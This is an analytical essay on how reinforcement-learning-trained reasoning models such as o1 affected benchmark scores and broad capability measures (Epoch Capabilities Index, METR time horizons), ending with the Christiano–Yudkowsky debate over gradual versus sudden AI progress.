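A language model writes one token at a time and does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each. If it has to answer a hard problem immediately, it can do very little calculation first. Writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, lets it do more calculation before answering and build on earlier steps.

Reinforcement learning makes a model better at writing these chains. Developers collect problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or programming tasks with automatic tests. The model tries each problem several times. A try earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, start from a common method that compares each try with the others:

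advantage = reward − average reward on that problem

Suppose 4 of 16 tries succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the successful tries slightly more likely and those in the failed tries slightly less likely. If all 16 tries succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

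The model can learn how to reason without anyone showing it. For example, if checking its work leads to right answers more often, training makes it check its work more often. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when stuck.

The trained model also does better when it can think for longer. OpenAI tested this on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians in the US. o1's score rose smoothly with the logarithm of compute, both for reinforcement learning and for thinking. Running the model many times on each problem helped too. It solved 74% of the 2024 problems with one try each, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a separate scoring system chose from 1,000.

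### The ideas before o1

The main ingredients of reasoning models were public by 2023. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that large language models could solve more multi-step problems without extra training when the prompt included examples with the steps written out. The same year, Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out solutions, kept the ones that reached the right answer, trained the model on them and repeated the process. This method is close to reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1, except that the model doesn't learn directly from its failures.

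In 2023, OpenAI researchers trained a separate model to grade each step of a mathematical solution. It was better at picking out correct solutions than a model trained to judge only the final result. OpenAI has not published enough to show whether o1 used this kind of grading.

People who worked on computer-checked proofs also recognised the approach. Jason Rute wrote on launch day, in the Lean community's discussion *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (2024), that o1 closely resembled theorem-proving methods that already worked and that combined search with self-improvement through reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero had combined both in 2017.

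The direction of progress was foreseeable, but the size of the gain was much less so. OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023, according to Epoch AI, but outsiders saw the results only when the company announced them.

### o1's scores

These are the percentages of questions that OpenAI says each model answered correctly with one try:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
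| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics, easier) | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (very hard science questions) | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| – Physics questions only | 59.5 | 89.4 | 92.8 |
| – Chemistry questions only | 40.2 | 59.9 | 65.6 |
| – Biology questions only | 61.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |

(The text of the same announcement gives GPT-4o 12% on AIME, which makes little difference to the comparison.)

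The gains were very uneven. o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics but only 8 in biology, perhaps because the physics questions need more calculation. The gain on MMLU was about 3 points, although GPT-4o had less room for improvement there. In OpenAI's blind comparisons, people strongly preferred o1-preview's answers for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

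OpenAI announced these scores only four months after it released GPT-4o, so the improvement on AIME was sudden for anyone outside the company. People inside may have seen more gradual progress. OpenAI later showed a chart in which an early version of o1 scored around 25% on AIME with about a ten-thousandth of the compute of its successor, o3. Epoch AI thinks the chart counts only the compute for reasoning training.

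### A gain of about tenfold

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI converted the improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. Their method has four steps:

1. Take several ordinary models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-shaped curve that predicts their benchmark scores from their pre-training compute.
2. Pair a reasoning model with the ordinary model it probably came from, such as o1 with GPT-4o.
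3. Read off the curve how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the reasoning model's score.
4. Divide that by the compute that the ordinary model actually used.

For example, suppose ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by 3.5. An ordinary model that gets 50% of questions right would then get 78% with ten times the compute. If its reasoning version also gets 78%, the gain from reasoning is equivalent to ten times the compute.

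Ho and Berg estimated a gain of about 9 from GPT-4o to o1 on GPQA Diamond. They repeated the analysis with several OpenAI models on the hardest MATH problems and a mock version of AIME, and also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results were broadly similar, with a central estimate of about 10 and a range of 1 to 100.

That range is wide partly because the curve flattens as scores approach 100%. With the odds in the example above, going from 50% to 52% takes 1.16 times the compute, but going from 94% to 96% takes 2.2 times. A few lucky answers can therefore change the estimate a lot when a model's score is already near 100%.

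Ho and Berg think the gain is plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. The gain is slightly above Ho and colleagues' estimate of 7.2 for the Transformer but far below Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 77. Both Transformer estimates are based on predicting text rather than answering exam questions.

If efficiency was already tripling every year, a ninefold gain equals two years of progress. Because o1 arrived four months after GPT-4o, it was about 1.7 years ahead of trend on GPQA Diamond. At Ho's later guess of tenfold a year, which includes gains from reasoning training itself, o1 was only about seven months ahead. This makes o1 a big advance for a single method, but even the top of Ho and Berg's range would fall far short of a ten-year jump.

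### Training or thinking time?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could estimate the gains from reasoning training and from extended thinking separately. The two gains were about equal, and they multiply, so if the total gain is tenfold, each contributes about 3.2-fold.

This split probably overstates the gain from training. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain attributed to training must come from longer answers. Turning on extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. But a model without reasoning training would probably make poor use of so many tokens. There may be no single correct way to divide the credit between training and longer answers, as with AlphaGo's neural networks and the graphics chips they ran on.

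The tenfold figure also overstates the improvement because reasoning models give longer answers. Ho and Berg think reasoning training added less than 20% to the compute used to train most of these models, but each answer costs much more. A version of GPT-4o with ten times the pre-training compute would also cost more to run, though not by nearly as much. Under the Chinchilla recipe, it would have about 3.2 times as many parameters and so cost about 3.2 times as much per token. The extra cost of reasoning matters little to someone trying to solve one important research problem, but a lot to a company serving millions of people.

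### How far to trust the estimate

Matching each reasoning model to a non-reasoning counterpart is partly guesswork. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in more than its reasoning training, and o3 may be built on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. If a reasoning model also had better pre-training than its counterpart, the method overstates the gain from reasoning training.

Another problem lowers the estimate. The curve attributes all the improvement within the GPT series to compute, although later models also had better methods. It therefore overstates the effect of extra compute and understates how much GPT-4o would have needed to catch up.

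The choice of tests is probably the more serious problem for measuring broad ability. Reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs, and gained more than 5 points on most of the others. Two of the benchmarks with little or no gain tested writing fiction and working out where a photograph was taken. But benchmarks mostly have clear answers that are easy to check, which reinforcement learning also needs, so the share of ordinary work that benefits little from reasoning could be much higher than 10%.

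Ho and Berg acknowledge this but don't think ease of checking explains everything. Reasoning models also beat GPT-4.5 on a test of creative, open-ended answers, even though OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model, with more compute.

### New ability or better use of old ability?

Reasoning training could give a model new abilities, or it could make the model use existing ones more reliably. Researchers try to separate these by giving the original model, called the base model, many tries at each problem. They count a problem as solved if any try succeeds. If each try has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

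1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries. Training that raises the chance per try from 2% to 60% makes the model far more useful, even though the base model could already produce a solution.

Much of the gain seems to be of this kind. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that trained models did better with one try, but base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to 25 questions it rarely got right, they found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

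*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a similar result for a small model. After training, the model solved 29 school mathematics problems that the base model had got wrong, but the base model could solve each of them within 64 tries.

Other experiments did find new successes. In *h1* (2025), researchers trained a model on linked problems that gradually became longer. The trained model then beat the original on even longer problems when both had 128 tries at each one. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model trained in stages got a perfect score on one family of puzzles.

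*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, found both effects when it gave models up to 1,024 tries at each problem. In mathematics, training usually raised the share of problems solved with one try but lowered the share solved within 1,024. On a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, training raised both shares, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one try and from 34% to 51% within 1,024.

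Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' strategies and found that in 12.7% of cases, the trained model used one that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. That is weak evidence of new strategies, because 16 answers is a small sample. If the base model used a strategy 5% of the time, there would still be a 44% chance that none of the 16 answers used it.

Chess allows a closer look because researchers can calculate the probability a model assigns to every legal move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on human games, then on written-out lines of play, and finally with reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder ones, it sometimes brought a correct move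 from below 5% probability into the model's top three. It also made the model more confident in some wrong moves, which helps explain why the chance of succeeding at least once in many tries improved so little.

The disagreement may come mostly from the researchers' choices of base model and task. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, notes that a model can have every skill a problem needs and still never combine them by chance. In reinforcement learning, such a model never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. In Qu's experiments with small models, a modest number of worked examples of combining the skills produced occasional successes, which reinforcement learning could then improve on substantially.

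If reasoning training mostly builds on what pre-training provides, it should work better on stronger base models. Shen and colleagues found this in chess and mathematics. Models pre-trained on more data improved faster as reinforcement learning increased, while weakly trained models made limited gains. Reasoning training therefore looks somewhat like a scale-dependent innovation. The same training might have achieved little with the language models of 2019, and would have caused a bigger jump if nobody had tried it until 2026.

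This also suggests that giving GPT-4o hundreds of tries at checkable problems could have provided a partial warning. The tries could have shown some of the ability that reasoning training later made reliable, but not when a developer would find a way to bring it out.

### Scaling up after o1

o1 was followed by quick further gains. OpenAI (2025) released o3 in April 2025 after increasing both training compute and thinking by another factor of ten. Outside experts found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI gives it a score of 83.3%, compared with o1's 77.3%. That multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1.5, while the step from GPT-4o to o1 had multiplied them by 3.3. The first step was larger on this test, but it says little about harder tasks such as long programming projects.

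Developers could increase reinforcement learning this quickly because they had started with so little. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a rival with scores similar to o1's, took 6 × 10^23 operations, or about 20% of the compute used to pre-train its base model. Khatri and colleagues put the share at only 3.75% for R1-Zero, a related DeepSeek model. The largest training runs of the time used more than 10^26 operations, so reinforcement learning would match them after two or three more tenfold increases. Epoch AI expected that to happen within about a year, after which growth would slow from tenfold every few months to about fourfold a year. The rapid scale-up may be one reason why broad capability indices rose faster after 2024.

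Reinforcement learning also seems to need larger increases than thinking time does to produce the same gain. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared OpenAI's reasoning models and found that developers typically needed 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times as much thinking. He argues that such increases will soon be impractical, so most further gains from this approach will require longer and more expensive answers.

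Once a method is in place, its progress can be quite predictable. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time to study how scores rise during reinforcement learning. They fitted this curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises. If B is 1, using 4M of compute gives 80% of the possible gain, and 16M gives 94%.

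In their longest run, which took 100,000 hours of chip time, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted performance in the second half. The test problems were new but came from the same collection as the training problems, so the result doesn't show that performance on unfamiliar tasks is equally predictable. Cheng and colleagues similarly forecast performance at twice the compute they had used to fit their curves. Their forecasts worked well in mathematics but were less reliable in programming and planning.

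The ceiling depends on the method. In one of Khatri and colleagues' tests, doing the calculations in the model's last layer more precisely raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. If those estimates are right, no amount of extra reinforcement learning would have taken the old version to 61%. But the gain was only nine points, and the same fix made little difference in their final recipe for a model of the same size. They also found that some methods that did better in short runs did worse in long ones.

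More recently, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reported smooth gains from reinforcement learning, including on tasks not used in training. Meta also penalised the model for thinking too long. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by writing longer chains of thought, then abruptly learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and finally improved again by writing more. If this works for other models, reasoning models' answers may become less expensive relative to those of ordinary models.

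## Do broad measures of capability show jumps?

A jump in scores on one test is weak evidence of a jump in general ability, because test scores tend to jump even when ability rises steadily. Researchers have therefore combined many tests into broader measures of AI capability. These show a modest jump when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and a lasting change in the rate of progress around the same time.

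### Why one score can leap

If a model is much too weak for a test, it gets almost everything wrong, and small improvements don't change its score. Once it can answer some of the questions, it is usually close to answering many others, so the score climbs quickly. It levels off when few questions are left. A logistic curve describes this pattern:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty, measured on the same scale. If the questions are all about equally hard, the constant a is large and the rise is steeper.

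Suppose a is 0.3, the test's difficulty is 150, and the best model's capability rises by exactly 15 points a year:

| Month | Capability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 5% |
| 4 | 145 | 18% |
| 8 | 150 | 50% |
| 12 | 155 | 82% |
| 16 | 160 | 95% |

The score rises from about 5% to 95% in 16 months, although capability growth never speeds up. If the questions varied more in difficulty and a were 0.1, the same rise would take almost four years.

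Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, have followed a similar path. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

Steady growth of 15 points a year would produce this rise in 14 months if a were about 0.38. But if a were 0.2, capability would have had to grow almost twice as fast. We can't determine from the two scores which value is right, so they are compatible with steady growth but aren't evidence for it.

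Epoch AI audited FrontierMath and corrected errors in 42% of the problems in its four tiers, which raised scores, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Some of the apparent improvement since 2025 may therefore come from the corrections.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about sudden gains since Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* in 2022. The paper called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, after which scores rose sharply.

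Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that harsh scoring creates most of these jumps. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules. One rule gives credit only if the whole answer is exactly right, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, its improvement looked smooth. They also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

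Harsh scoring explains many of the jumps, but some may still matter. A bank transfer with one wrong digit is useless, so a harsh score may be the right one for judging when a system becomes useful, while partial credit is better for anticipating the improvement.

Newer evidence also suggests that some thresholds don't come from the scoring. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of several sizes on the same data. On some tests of knowledge and school mathematics, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell below about 2.2, then began to improve. The threshold remained when the researchers used smoother scores.

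Even these thresholds may partly reflect which tasks a model was trained on. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt found in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that emergence gradually disappeared as they trained models on the kind of task in the test.

Emergence in this sense is sudden with respect to scale, but not necessarily in time. If an ability appears over a tenfold increase in compute, and developers quadruple their compute every year, it will take about 20 months to appear. It could appear all at once if a developer skips the sizes in between. For general capability, it matters more whether many abilities jump together.

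### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the logistic curve to many benchmarks at once, using the method Ho and colleagues developed in the *Rosetta Stone* paper. It estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, by finding the values that together best reproduce the recorded scores.

Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks. The paper used 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. Overlaps in which benchmarks the models were tested on make comparisons possible. For example, if one model has scores on benchmarks A and B, and another on B and C, their scores on B help place both models and all three benchmarks on the same scale.

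The fit determines only how far apart models are, so Epoch AI chose the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't force the index to rise steadily over time.

The leap on FrontierMath came with a much smaller rise on the index. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives Tier 4 scores of under 10% for Claude Opus 4.5, about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 came out five months after Opus 4.5 and scored at least 65 percentage points higher on Tier 4, but only about 9 points higher on the index. Part of the gap on FrontierMath is probably due to the companies' different strengths, since Claude models had tended to be better at programming than at mathematics.

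Any single number hides differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming benchmark, and worse on one that involves images. The index also relies heavily on mathematics and reasoning tests, so a jump in an ability that few benchmarks measure would hardly change it.

### METR's time horizon

METR instead measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The formula is another logistic curve:

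chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success on a particular task as long as its horizon can also be far from even. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

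The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A computer can score them, and a person can do them without knowing much about an existing project. This makes them tidier than most real work, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks, estimates that the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, or grew about 3.6-fold a year. The doubling time falls to 131 days (about 7-fold a year) for models since 2023, and to 89 days (about 17-fold a year) for models since 2024.

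These rates depend on the choice of tasks. With the older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 look faster. Also, only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those.

The two broad measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line relating their capability scale to the logarithm of the time horizon accounted for 85% of the variation. Each doubling of the horizon goes with roughly 4.5 points in the index's current units, so steady growth on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

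### The acceleration of 2024

Growth in both measures sped up in 2024. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of models that had set a new record on the index. The best fit rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. In the same kind of analysis, METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024.

The size and date of the change are uncertain, because only 17 models had set records. Epoch AI's 90% range for the speed-up on the index is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and its range for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also didn't compare the two lines with a smooth curve that gets steadily steeper.

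The April date is odd if reasoning models caused the acceleration, because OpenAI didn't release the first ones until September. A misdated score may partly explain it. The analysis gives Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132 and dates it to May 2024. In later data from Epoch AI, the May version scores 127, and a version released in September scores 133. Dating the higher score four months too early could have made the estimated start of the acceleration earlier.

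Requiring the lines to meet could have had the same effect. If capability jumped in September and then grew faster, two connected lines would have to begin rising earlier to reach the higher level.

In a later report, Epoch AI allowed for a jump. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and tested how well each predicted the next six months. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall on the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests.

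A fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration, as a single straight line fitted the results best. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems, without outside tools. There was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. But the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

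| Measure | Old pace | New pace | Speed-up | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities index, connected lines | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 | April 2024 |
| *Rosetta Stone* scale, automatic test | 0.35 units a year | 0.69 units a year | 1.95 | April 2024 |
| Capabilities index, separate lines | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | About 2.2 | September 2024 |
| Time horizon (logarithm) | – | – | 1.4 | October 2024 |

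In mid-September 2024, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at 132.6, according to Epoch AI. This puts the jump at 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. It is probably the clearest jump on any broad measure, but it is far below the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

The faster growth that followed the jump soon raised scores more than the jump itself had. If the old trend had continued, the best model in June 2026 would have scored about 144. The actual leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5. The jump accounts for about a quarter of that difference, and the faster growth accounts for the rest.

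This comparison depends on the old trend being as slow as 6 points a year, a figure that comes from only ten models. Ho and colleagues used their own data to extend the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, and found that it only slightly underestimated the next year's models.

Part of the slow growth before 2024 came after GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year from March 2023, while the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. GPT-4 kept its lead because progress almost stopped for a year after it, not because it was itself a jump. In Epoch AI's longer series, it scored about 7 points more than GPT-3.5 had a year earlier, which is close to the usual pace at the time. The next model to take the lead, Claude 3 Opus, was less than a point ahead of GPT-4.

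### Did any model in 2026 break the trend?

None of the models that Epoch AI lists as setting records in 2026 was well above the faster trend on the day of its release. The September figures come from Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

| Model | Released | Score | Trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February | 156.2 | 157.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March | 158.5 | 158.2 | +0.3 |
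| GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 166 | About 165.5 | Under 1 |

The largest difference, for GPT-5.5 Pro, equals about six weeks of progress. GPT-6 Astra is a better test of the trend than the others, because Epoch AI had fitted the line before it had a score for that model. (Scores can shift by a point or so as more results arrive, so small differences mean little.)

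The list doesn't include Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR added an early version of that model in May 2026 and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The website Globaia puts METR's highest measurement, from April 2026, at roughly 17 hours.

That would be a large increase, but perhaps not much of a jump above the trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. If horizons double every 89 days, the best model in April should have reached about 15 hours, so 17 hours is close to the trend. If they double every 131 days, it should have reached about 11 hours, so 17 hours is almost three months ahead. The uncertainty in the measurements is larger than either gap.

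In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether progress was speeding up again. He cautioned that one striking result on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, was a single data point. It might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the developer couldn't repeat.

### Was reasoning a one-time addition?

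If reasoning caused the acceleration, growth might slow once developers have got most of the benefit. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* proposed in February 2026 that METR's data fit this pattern. Its main model treats the time horizon as the product of two parts:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base part covers pre-training and ordinary post-training. The reasoning part is zero for models without reasoning. Each part follows an S-shaped curve over time, growing quickly at first and then levelling off. γ₁ and γ₂ are constants.

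The product grows roughly exponentially only if new curves start rising as old ones level off. In the fitted model, the base part passed its turning point in November 2024, and the reasoning part was projected to reach its turning point in June 2026. An S-shaped curve is at half its final height at its turning point, so reasoning could at most double its contribution after that. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattens.

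The paper also fitted one S-shaped curve to the time horizons, with a turning point in June 2025. METR's estimates around that date were roughly 100 minutes, so the curve should level off at about twice that, or 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the data, had already reached 289 minutes on the same set of tasks, though with a very wide error range. The 17-hour figure from April 2026 is about five times the ceiling, so this simpler curve was clearly wrong.

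The two-part model also did badly, even before its forecast flattened. The last AI model in its data had a horizon of about 160 minutes in November 2025. Doubling every seven months would take that to about four and a half hours by April 2026, and the forecast was similar. The actual result was almost four times as long. The new set of tasks tends to give higher figures for recent AI models, but it raised GPT-5's horizon by only 55%, too little to explain the gap.

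There is less evidence about the predicted slowdown after July, because METR's tasks are too easy for the newest models. The capabilities index shows no slowdown up to September. It rose by about 3.5 points between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which would normally correspond to most of a doubling in the time horizon.

These results are stronger evidence against the forecast than against the general idea. Someone who still accepts the model could say a new breakthrough kept growth going. The paper also presents the forecast as a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous prediction. Its warning about fitting curves to so few models still applies, and it also applies to METR's trend. METR similarly objects to S-shaped curves because small changes in the early data can move the predicted ceiling enormously.

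### How long would a new acceleration take to notice?

Ho and colleagues simulated models whose capability suddenly began to grow twice as fast, produced benchmark scores for them, and checked how long after the change their method could detect it. With a moderate amount of noise, it took two to three months.

Noise affected detection time much more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half to four times the usual level made detection take about four times as long. Fourfold or eightfold accelerations were only slightly quicker to detect than a doubling. When all models sped up, detection was 27% faster than when only a quarter of them did.

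The method also raises many false alarms. The 38% rate mentioned earlier is an average, and the rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose there is a 10% chance that progress has accelerated, and the method always detects a real acceleration. At the average rate, an alarm would then be correct only about 23% of the time. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

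The method can also miss real changes. On the historical record, it found the 1.95-fold acceleration of 2024, which fell just short of the twofold threshold for an alarm. Epoch AI's fuller analysis used data up to December 2025, about 20 months after the change it identified.

A simpler check is whether a new leading model scores outside the range Epoch AI expects. In June 2026, its 90% range ran from about 3 points below the trend to 5 points above it. If growth doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the best model would be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months, and it would take more than four months to rise above the range. For a single model to stand out, a sudden jump would have to equal about four months of progress at 14 points a year.

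A new acceleration may already be under way at Anthropic. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI had sped up research there. According to Globaia, METR estimated that progress at the company had about doubled, based partly on evidence from unreleased models. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

Public scores could eventually provide an independent check. If the trend fitted in September continues, a leading model released at the end of 2026 should score about 170, and a score above 176 would be outside the expected range.

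## Could one new idea, developed in private, still produce a jump?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from systems that their developers chose to make public. A company could find an important idea, keep it secret and show only the finished system. Whether that would look like a jump depends on how far ahead one idea can put the company and how long the company can keep it private.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

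The best-known argument about this is between Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human preferences, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano made the case for gradual progress in a 2018 essay, and the two argued about it at length in September 2021. Yudkowsky had already debated the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. According to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries.

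Christiano expects weaker versions of any very powerful AI to come first. If the powerful version would be enormously valuable, the weaker one should already be worth a lot, so companies will build and sell it. Their profits attract investment, which pays for more researchers, and those researchers find the easy improvements early. A newcomer with one clever idea then has to beat an industry that has spent huge sums on similar systems. He applies the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. If one system could reach superintelligence in a day, an earlier system could probably have done it in a month, and would have got there first.

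He expects this to show up in the economy too, with world output doubling over some four-year period (about 19% growth a year) before it ever doubles in one year.

Yudkowsky agrees that there are always precursors, but thinks they can have almost none of the final system's effect. One of his examples is a nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. If a reactor starts with a million neutrons and each generation is 0.1% smaller than the last, about 45 neutrons remain after 10,000 generations. If a reactor with almost the same design starts with as many neutrons but each generation is 0.1% larger, it has about 22 billion after 10,000 generations.

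Yudkowsky thinks intelligence may have thresholds like this, because human brains are quite similar to chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build reactors. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI developers work directly on making their systems useful. This resembles AI Impacts' finding that features jump more often than the performance people care about most. Yudkowsky accepts that the two processes differ but doesn't think this shows that AI will improve smoothly. In his view, evolution still proved that a small change in design can bring a very general ability.

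They also disagree about how easily a field can miss something. Yudkowsky argues that important inventions often come from places where few people are investing. Many companies were spending money on better software in 2015, but no other team of about 15 people was building a Go program with a large company's chips. Christiano, like Brundage, thinks AlphaGo's jump amounted to only a few years of progress and happened because a large laboratory entered a field of individual programmers. He expected AI as a whole to become much too crowded for that. He also said that his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

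Yudkowsky and Christiano agree on much of the history, but it can support either of their views. Both accept that AlphaGo beat the trend, though they disagree about how much. When Yudkowsky asked whether adding Transformers would make the usual graphs jump, Christiano said not by much, partly because Transformers arrived before people were testing the tasks they helped with most. Yudkowsky answered that a dangerous system might start the same way, with a small gain on existing tests and much faster improvement on tasks that few people were watching.

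### What has happened since 2021

Christiano made more specific predictions than Yudkowsky. He expected AI products to start out with little value and improve steadily, and investment to rise enormously before AI became transformative. Yudkowsky's view allows many outcomes. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if code-writing AI stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Christiano objected that a view like this shouldn't get credit every time something surprising happens.

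Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually gave probabilities for one question, whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced within days of each other that their models had done it. This result favours Yudkowsky's view by about two to one, so someone who had found both views equally plausible should have moved to about 67% for his, a modest change.

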